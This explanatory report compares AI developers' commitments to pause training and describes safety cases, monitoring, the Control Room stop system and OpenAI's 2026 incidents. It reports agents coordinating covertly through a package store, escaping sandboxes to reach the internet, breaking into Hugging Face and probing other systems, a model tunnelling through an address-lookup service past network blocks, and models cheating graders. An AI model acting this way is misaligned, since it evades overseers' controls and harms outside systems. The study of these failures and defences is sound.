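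It is unclear whether the filing triggers the duty to delay. The policy applies "highly capable" to a particular model, whereas Anthropic based its finding on a trend. The duty does cover a model that the company "will imminently develop", so a successor due soon could count. Even then, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors. The company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against the RSP, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

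Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development, using AI systems to search those logs for problems, and running systematic alignment tests. The company can do all of this while training continues.

### OpenAI's line at Critical

OpenAI has kept the same threshold for stopping training since its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories of risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower after safeguards, but could continue training one that rated High. If a model still rated Critical after safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it, except to make it safer.

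The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards during development only at Critical (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI had not yet determined what safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, so the framework requires it to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified them. This is a firm requirement, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt.

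The update also removed persuasion as a possible reason to stop, so under the present text even extreme persuasive ability would not by itself stop a run. In 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category, with a Critical level for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI dropped the category in 2025. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing.

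OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes these conditions from the company's announcement.

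OpenAI's duty to have safeguards therefore applies by default, though a rival's behaviour can relax it, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only when it has evidence about its rivals. If neither company knew how careful its rivals were, OpenAI would still have to meet its Critical standard, but Anthropic would have no duty to delay.

An internal safety group makes recommendations under OpenAI's framework, but management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

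The Critical clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. The framework is less clear about a model that might have reached Critical than about one that has, and OpenAI called its assessment at that point preliminary.

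### The missing rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was strengthening its monitoring, adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training.

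OpenAI does not appear to have released a rewritten Preparedness Framework by 18 November, when it published its account of how it manages risk from training to deployment. It described safety cases, stronger evidence of alignment during training and reviews between stages, and it has issued separate guidelines for the RL stage. These may well end up in the new framework. The April 2025 version seems to be the latest public one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

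Some of OpenAI's strongest statements have come from outside its framework. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed with the affected training work until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Her statement is stricter than the framework in one respect, because it does not depend on a formal finding that a model is Critical. But she was describing work already on hold, and OpenAI has not published a similar general rule.

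### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' frameworks from 2024 and 2025 ranged from an explicit promise to stop training to no promise to stop. Companies revise these documents often, so some of the wording described below may be out of date.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and reached version 3.0 in September 2025. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the first version, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached the company's warning thresholds before safeguards were ready. Under the 2025 revisions, the response to insufficient safeguards only "may involve" such a hold. Google could comply with either wording without ever pausing a training run. It has been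 firmer about deployment and wants a safety case first, including for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Since February 2025, Google has warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

Meta made a blunter promise in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It said it would stop developing a model that reached its Critical level, meaning that the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" creates a large exception, because a model would not be Critical, however dangerous it was, if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. The framework had no separate clause about rivals, but this definition could have much the same effect.

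xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concentrated on models in use in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It aimed, for example, for a model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests about dangerous topics, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In an emergency, it might shut down a running system. The framework gave no level of ability at which xAI would stop training, although the company had signed the Seoul commitments.

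Some companies also set testing intervals, which determine how soon they would learn that they should stop training. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's earlier policies called for them at every fourfold increase. Under its first framework, Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase. In the tenfold, four-month pretraining run described earlier, the first test would be due after about three and a half weeks at OpenAI, seven at Anthropic and ten at Google.

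| Company | Version and date | What stops training | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP 2.2, May 2025 | A new model matches one that needs stronger security than Anthropic has | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Interim measures; lower requirements if a rival passes the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic | RSP 3.4, July 2026 | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument while Anthropic is clearly ahead, or with weaker safeguards than rivals that are all demonstrably safe | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if comparison with rivals is central | No duty in a close race with a careless rival |
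| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), December 2023 | Critical risk remains after safeguards | Management; the board could overrule it | Work to make the model safer |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Critical capability without safeguards to match | Management, advised by a safety group | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
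| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | No fixed trigger | Internal governance councils | Adoption may depend on other companies |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Senior management | Counts only dangers that the model uniquely enables |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None stated | Not stated for training | None needed |

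### How binding the wording is

Companies wrote all of these promises themselves and can change them. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Trust, and the company need not give advance notice, because it only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It has issued nine versions in under three years. A promise that "we will delay" still constrains a company more than "we may" or "we aim to", because outsiders can point out when the company breaks the promise or changes it to avoid breaking it.

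By that standard, Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's Critical clause and Meta's stop rule were conditional commitments. Anthropic's remaining duties are also conditional commitments, but their conditions are much harder to meet. Google's hold on development and Anthropic's readiness to consider other pauses are statements of intent.

Critics have objected most strongly to Anthropic's change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, making it harder to build trust in future, both between laboratories and with governments. He credits the company for announcing this openly and in advance. In a second article, on the text of the new policy, he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the move from an unconditional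 policy to a conditional one as "massive", and argues that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start if it had always intended one.

The old policy was not quite unconditional, as the footnote about rivals shows, but the critics are right that Anthropic weakened the promise. Under version 2.2, missing safeguards were enough to stop training unless Anthropic invoked an exception and accepted the duties that came with it. Version 3.4 also requires a finding about competitors before training must stop. Anthropic doesn't really dispute this, but argues that the old promise could have made the world less safe. That defence depends on a separate argument about what rivals would do. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the strategy of specific commitments was itself a mistake.

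OpenAI's 2025 revision drew a more mixed response. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found it better organised than the 2023 version and welcomed its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so ailabwatch concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This means OpenAI could satisfy the rule for training at the Critical level with safeguards it merely believes are adequate.

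Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's recent measures as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He did not present the delay as something the RSP required. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The RSP contains no test for deciding when the company has reached that conclusion.

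## What must a training run pass before it may go on?

OpenAI has published the fullest account of a gate for training, though most of it concerns RL runs. In late September 2026 it issued initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs, and on 18 November it described the reviews a model goes through between training and release. These rules followed the Hugging Face break-in and two pauses in OpenAI's training. Some are in force and others are still proposals. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI had started to apply the September guidelines but expected to keep adjusting them.

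The guidelines require a team to write a safety case before it starts a frontier RL run. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is an outcome, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level. The evidence might be test results, and the argument explains why those results show that the run meets the objective. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as a particular sandbox and set of tools. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so passed tests are not a safety case without an explanation of why passing them makes the run safe.

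### A request to start

Suppose a research team at a company with these rules wants to train a newly pretrained model on software tasks. A thousand copies of the model will work at once, each with a terminal and web access, and the run will reward about ten million attempts. The team has already done a trial with a tenth of the compute. All figures for this run, including its pass marks, are invented.

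The head of safety immediately refuses the first version because the team asked for live web access. OpenAI thinks frontier training should do without it, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. So the team replaces the live web with a stored copy of the pages the tasks need and resubmits the request. This refusal required no testing because the rule was clear beforehand, but the rest of the safety case takes much more work.

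### Evidence that the run rewards the right things

OpenAI treats alignment training as the first line of defence. The team has to show that the run won't teach the model to cheat. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning the training data with AI agents as well as by hand, and tuning the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The team should also analyse earlier runs, because a grader that a previous model learned to fool will probably fail again.

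Automatic graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. If a grader scored this reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out its real plans. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of information. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if it states an intention to cheat instead of leaving it out, and measures this during training and again before deployment.

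Other tests cover how the model behaves. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists offline alignment tests and worst-case stress tests among the guidelines' headings. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises a test, and to set thresholds above which the run could not go ahead. Models that notice a test sometimes behave better and sometimes worse, so a high rate of recognition would make the other alignment results hard to interpret. That is reason enough to hold the run, even though it wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous.

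### Evidence that the model can't get out, and that someone would notice

For containment, the team must assume that the model will misbehave and show how little it could reach. OpenAI's research systems now combine sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate the job from the underlying computer, and network barriers around the whole cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a useful standard for these barriers. Compromising one job or supporting service should not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks.

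OpenAI tests the barriers by red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes, or contact agents they should be isolated from. The imagined team must also red-team every service its model could touch, including the store of web pages, because giving up live access removed one danger but added a component to secure.

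These tests use existing models as attackers, but the run is meant to produce a more capable one. OpenAI suggests red-teaming with checkpoints from the run itself, which helps if someone first checks that the test is safe. Even then, a barrier that holds against the checkpoint from week two may not hold against the one from week six, so the team has to repeat the containment tests at later gates.

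Monitoring needs high recall, which means catching a large share of the harmful actions that occur. But a monitor with high recall tends to raise many false alarms. If the ten million attempts average 50 actions each, the run contains 500 million actions. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless action in 10,000 would raise about 50,000 false alarms, or a thousand a day over 50 days, which is too many for anyone to investigate each one properly.

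OpenAI deals with this by monitoring in stages. Detectors that use little compute inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the investigators correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, people would have ten a day left to review. The system uses roughly a fifth as much compute as the inference it monitors. OpenAI requires it for RL training and evaluations with tools once a model reaches a set level of capability.

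The team must also store transcripts of its agents' actions where nobody can alter them. This gives investigators the reliable record they will need if there is an incident, though it won't prevent one.

### The decision

Before the first trial, the team and its reviewers wrote down four pass marks. The trial missed two, so the team fixed the faults and ran a second trial.

| Evidence | Pass mark | First trial | Second trial |
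|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded attempts in which the model cheated | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 12 of 3,000 checked | 0 of 3,000 checked |
| Alignment tests that the model recognised as tests | Below 10% | 6% | 7% |
| Routes out of the sandbox found in two weeks of attacks | None | 1 | None |
| Staged violations that the monitor caught | At least 98% | 495 of 500 | 494 of 500 |
| Decision | | Hold | Approve |

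After the first trial, reviewers put the run on hold because they found four cheats per thousand rewarded attempts and an open route out of the sandbox. Either finding would have been enough. Under a hold, unlike the earlier refusal, the team can keep the design and knows which results would get the run approved.

A run may still contain cheats even if the second sample contains none. When n random checks find no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, so the result just meets the pass mark. In a run with ten million rewarded attempts, that rate would still allow up to 10,000 rewarded cheats. The safety case therefore also needs the containment and monitoring evidence and a statement of the remaining risk.

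The monitor caught 494 of the 500 staged violations, but staff could only stage the kinds they had thought of, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by providing for dissents and pre-mortems. In a pre-mortem, staff imagine that the run has already gone badly wrong and work out how it might have happened. This gives a sceptic on the team a good opportunity to raise a danger the test designers missed.

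### Who can refuse

OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. IT之家 lists these managers as the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. This would be a big change from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which gives its safety group no veto.

Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw, and each of three independent reviewers has a 60% chance of spotting it. If each has a veto, the chance of stopping the run is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If stopping it takes a majority, the chance is about 65%. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary on the company's rules, argued for requiring four groups to sign off before training continued past a checkpoint. It cited the Challenger space shuttle, where engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it.

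The 94% figure is valid only if the reviewers are independent, and they may not be. They read the same document, written by people who want the run to happen, and at OpenAI they also share a chain of command. aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reports that a 2026 reorganisation put the safety teams under Glaese, whose job also covers research, and that she reports to the chief research officer. If that arrangement still holds, a head of safety who vetoes a run may be overruling her own superiors' plans. She can still do so, but that takes more courage than if she reported to the board.

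thezvi would like vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff too, so that they aren't all at one level of management. The board's Safety and Security Committee already has some power to hold things up. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, its chair said that it could, for instance, request delays of model releases until certain safeguards were in place. He didn't mention training runs. In its November account, OpenAI said that the committee may oversee its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient at each stage, which include research, but it didn't promise that the committee would review every run.

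OpenAI also wants the managers responsible for a run to be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives the people who most want the run a personal reason to make it safe, but also a reason to play down near misses that could hurt their ratings. The audits and internal transparency that the guidelines recommend are meant to make that harder.

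### When an alert stops the run

The imagined run has now started. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room tracks such a job. The job gets a unique ID when it starts. Each time it needs output from the model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the run, a person or a monitor uses Control Room to mark the ID as terminated, and the engine then rejects the job's further requests. Stopping the run therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI chose this design because researchers keep changing that code, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard.

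OpenAI says Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. The delay comes from a cache of recent permissions, which helps the system cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engine refuses all requests until the service is back. By mid-November this protection covered frontier research, and OpenAI was extending it to other work, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

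Noticing the problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than 35 seconds. Under rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing something worrying. If the alert has the highest priority, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. If both steps took all the time allowed, the run would stop after 60 minutes and 35 seconds. If each of the thousand copies acts once every ten seconds, they would take about 3,500 actions in the last 35 seconds and more than 360,000 in total. A monitor that can order a stop by itself would therefore save much more time than a faster Control Room.

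Under the September guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it within a set time. That rule is sensible for overnight alerts, but it would not have covered OpenAI's incident of 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor caught the research model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as expected, people were unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

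An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has seen the alert. It would be safer to pause the run automatically unless a named person decides within the time limit that it can continue and records why. The August rule came close, requiring staff to show that the alert was false, but it relied on them to carry out the pause. Control Room could now enforce the automatic pause.

There is little public evidence of how well Control Room works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results or figures for how often it has stopped jobs and how many of those stops were false alarms. A stop doesn't undo actions the agents have already taken. The underlying research process may also keep running, although it can get no more output from the model through the controlled system. In an RL run, losing that output should halt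 the learning fairly soon, because the model can't make new attempts.

### From training to internal use and release

When the RL run ends, the model goes through another safety review before staff may use it for practical work, and a further one before release. These reviews need different evidence because OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, the company is less sure that the model is aligned, so it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. When staff start using the model for practical work, they give it wider access, and the company has to rely more on the model behaving well and on controls in the surrounding systems. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

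The imagined model might pass the first gate easily and fail the second. Suppose it tried to exceed its permissions 20 times during the run and the sandbox stopped it every time. The containment worked, but those 20 attempts count against connecting the model to the company's code. thezvi thinks the guidelines should count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if safeguards prevent it or the model strategically gives it up. This would help reviewers at the second gate, because successful containment could otherwise hide an alignment problem.

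A failed review doesn't necessarily waste all the training. OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to do more RL on its base model. The imagined team could likewise go back to an earlier checkpoint, fix the graders and ask for a new run.

But by then other projects may have used the faulty model, for instance to generate training data or grade other models' answers. OpenAI therefore wants developers to be able to trace every such use and remove its effects. This is one of the best ideas in the guidelines, because rolling back one model does not fix a second one that has already learned from it.

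### What safety cases borrow from nuclear power and aviation

Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Industries such as energy and transport had traditionally approached safety by following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question that approach, because a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. In a safety case, the company must explain why its system is safe enough in the specific setting where it will be used.

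Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea of the safety case but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing the system and keep revising it until the system is retired. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed were written after a model already existed, to show that it was safe to deploy because testers had found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers do test how an engine copes with birds, but test results are a small part of the argument that an aircraft is safe, which rests mainly on careful engineering decisions throughout its design.

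They also found gaps in the reasoning of some AI safety cases. One template includes evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They add that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI unless AI developers adopt the methods that made them useful there.

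This criticism is mostly right, though it concerns earlier proposals, and OpenAI's guidelines answer part of it. The imagined team had to justify its design decisions about data, graders and the sandbox before the run. But its safety case started from an already pretrained model. Feakins and colleagues would want the case to cover the pretraining data and any new architecture that might make the model's reasoning harder to read. They object to a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. On their view, OpenAI would need to extend the same case to pretraining.

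David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft its Preparedness Framework, doubts that specific rules can fix this kind of problem. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he argues that frontier laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He thinks OpenAI's habit of rushing from one launch to the next prevents this. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

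Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in older industries, and that critics fear false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective. The harder problem for AI is showing that a risk is as low as a safety case claims. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. By the same 3/n rule as before, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show from experience alone that the risk is below that level.

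An aircraft engineer can calculate a very small probability of failure from the known failure rates of parts and how they interact, but nobody can yet do this for the weights of a frontier model. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but still wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. For now, the documents are better described as structured risk assessments, and a run that passes could still be dangerous.

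### What the guidelines leave out

The September guidelines don't cover pretraining, and Control Room does little to address it. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for research jobs that involve agentic inference, in which a model produces output while working as an agent. This requirement doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining, which only predicts stored text. Refusing requests for output wouldn't stop pretraining either, because it makes no such requests. OpenAI may have internal rules for starting pretraining, but under its published rules a team could use months of compute on a much larger model before it had to write its first safety case.

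Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, also questions OpenAI's starting assumption. He thinks the company takes it for granted that RL must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would expect it to do RL only if it could first guarantee that training won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. This is closer to a traditional safety case, which starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Such a guarantee is very hard to give, and a company that took this requirement literally might have to hold its largest runs for a long time.

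OpenAI has published no numerical pass marks. It recommends blocking thresholds for test recognition without giving a figure, and it hasn't said how much cheating or remaining risk would stop a run. Exact numbers would be hard to justify for every test, and a good result on one measure can hide a bad one elsewhere, but a developer could at least write down its thresholds before each run and publish them afterwards. In the imagined case, the first trial failed because the reviewers had set the limit at one cheat in a thousand rewarded attempts. If they had chosen five in a thousand after seeing the result, the same grader would have passed.

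## What happened when OpenAI stopped training in 2026?

OpenAI held back training twice in 2026, both times after its agents reached the internet from an environment built to keep them offline. It first slowed training on 20 July, when it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It lifted the slowdown in stages and restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. It then paused training from 20 September to 1 October.

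### Why a failure in testing led to a pause in training

The agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills, but some of the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had not planned to release. In May, during reinforcement learning runs for several such models, agents that should have worked alone began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. On 26 May, one of them used the store to reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe the network, and that these attempts became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind most of the activity.

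Stopping RL runs after a failure in testing made sense because the runs used infrastructure with the same flaws and could have kept reinforcing the behavior.

OpenAI missed two chances to catch the problem sooner. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or grasp what the messages meant. By then, heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out the package store. Security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the store. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests before anyone understood what had gone wrong, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

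The test's design made things worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some searched other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI discovered the activity only on 19 July, after a security alert. The next day the company connected it to the Hugging Face break-in, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

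### The emergency stop and the two-week pause

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This would have halted a lot of RL training at once. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

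The two-week pause was narrower, covering RL training on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. During the pause, staff tightened security, attacked the company's own research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and gave no start or end date. It must have fallen within the 29 days after the emergency stop. In early August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

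Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026) reports a smaller precedent, in which an internal model spent two weeks out of service after putting a researcher's access key into a public code repository in May. That stopped the use of an existing model, so Forlini's claim may still be true of training.

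### Astra and the Critical level

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move into more secure environments, with OpenAI moving safety and alignment work first.

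The company then spent most of the month gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop attacks from known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level.

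Some reporting, including Forlini's on 18 August, described Astra as Critical when OpenAI was still saying only that it might be. The difference matters because OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient safeguards. By the time OpenAI formally found Astra to be Critical, it had also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release, so the finding did not lead to a halt.

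OpenAI deserves credit for acting on a suspicion, because waiting for certainty would have meant training a possibly Critical model under the old controls for another three and a half weeks. But some Astra training continued throughout August under new requirements that OpenAI had written itself, and the framework doesn't make clear whether that was allowed.

### The hold on the largest run

For more than two weeks, OpenAI held back certain larger RL runs meant for future versions of Astra. The largest run restarted on 28 August. If OpenAI had held it back since the emergency stop, the hold lasted 39 days.

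It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI delayed the run or paused it after it had started. In August the company called the run "planned", which suggests it had not begun. On 1 September it said it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused", so part of the run may have taken place before the hold.

In August OpenAI said that before proceeding it would use smaller runs and evaluations to assess the models' behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. When it announced the restart, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place but didn't say what alignment evidence had been enough for this run.

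OpenAI did publish results for Astra. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the test was built around a failure that OpenAI already knew about. The results are also for the existing Astra, while the run would produce a later version with much more RL training.

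| | First pause, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| What stopped | From 20 July, research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access; for two weeks, RL training of the latest models meant for deployment; from 7 August, Astra work below the new security standard; until 28 August, the largest planned RL run |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations, other research, work on customer products, and Astra work that met the new standard |
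| What had to be true to resume | Each workload met new requirements for isolation, network access and monitoring; for the largest run, OpenAI also wanted tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Who decided | OpenAI; its August posts name no individual or committee |
| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays" to frontier research, with no total; monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored |

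No government ordered any of this, as far as is publicly known. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra's release. OpenAI said on 26 August that it was writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that responsibility was unclear at first.

### What the monitoring costs

The pause delayed OpenAI once, but the monitoring introduced with it uses compute on every run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Monitoring is a smaller share of a whole RL run's compute, because the run also uses compute to update the model's weights.

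Suppose, with invented figures, that inference takes 70% of a run's compute. Monitoring all of that inference would add 14% to the run's total compute. On the same chips, each 90-day run would take almost 103 days, a delay nearly as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. The company could add chips to finish on time, but those chips would be unavailable for other work.

Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors were not running on the hacking test. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that evidence 20% looks worthwhile, though the monitors would probably do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident.

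Other costs are harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune, which published Forlini's report, that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That excludes the cost of the engineers OpenAI moved to security, safety and alignment work, and whatever it lost by finishing models later.

### The network incident of 20 September

Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model reached the internet during a training run. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on OpenAI's own report. The search tool returned nothing useful, and the network blocked the agent when it tried to contact search engines and a public chatbot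 directly. The agent then found that the service for looking up web addresses was still connected to the internet, and used it to pass questions to a chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about how to get further onto the web.

A monitor raised the alarm at 10:02, twelve minutes after the event, and a human reviewer confirmed it three minutes later, according to Infobae. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August for its most serious alerts, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 unless they could show that the alarm was false. The run ended at 12:34, about two hours after that deadline.

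The run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this early, but the detection did little good while the run continued.

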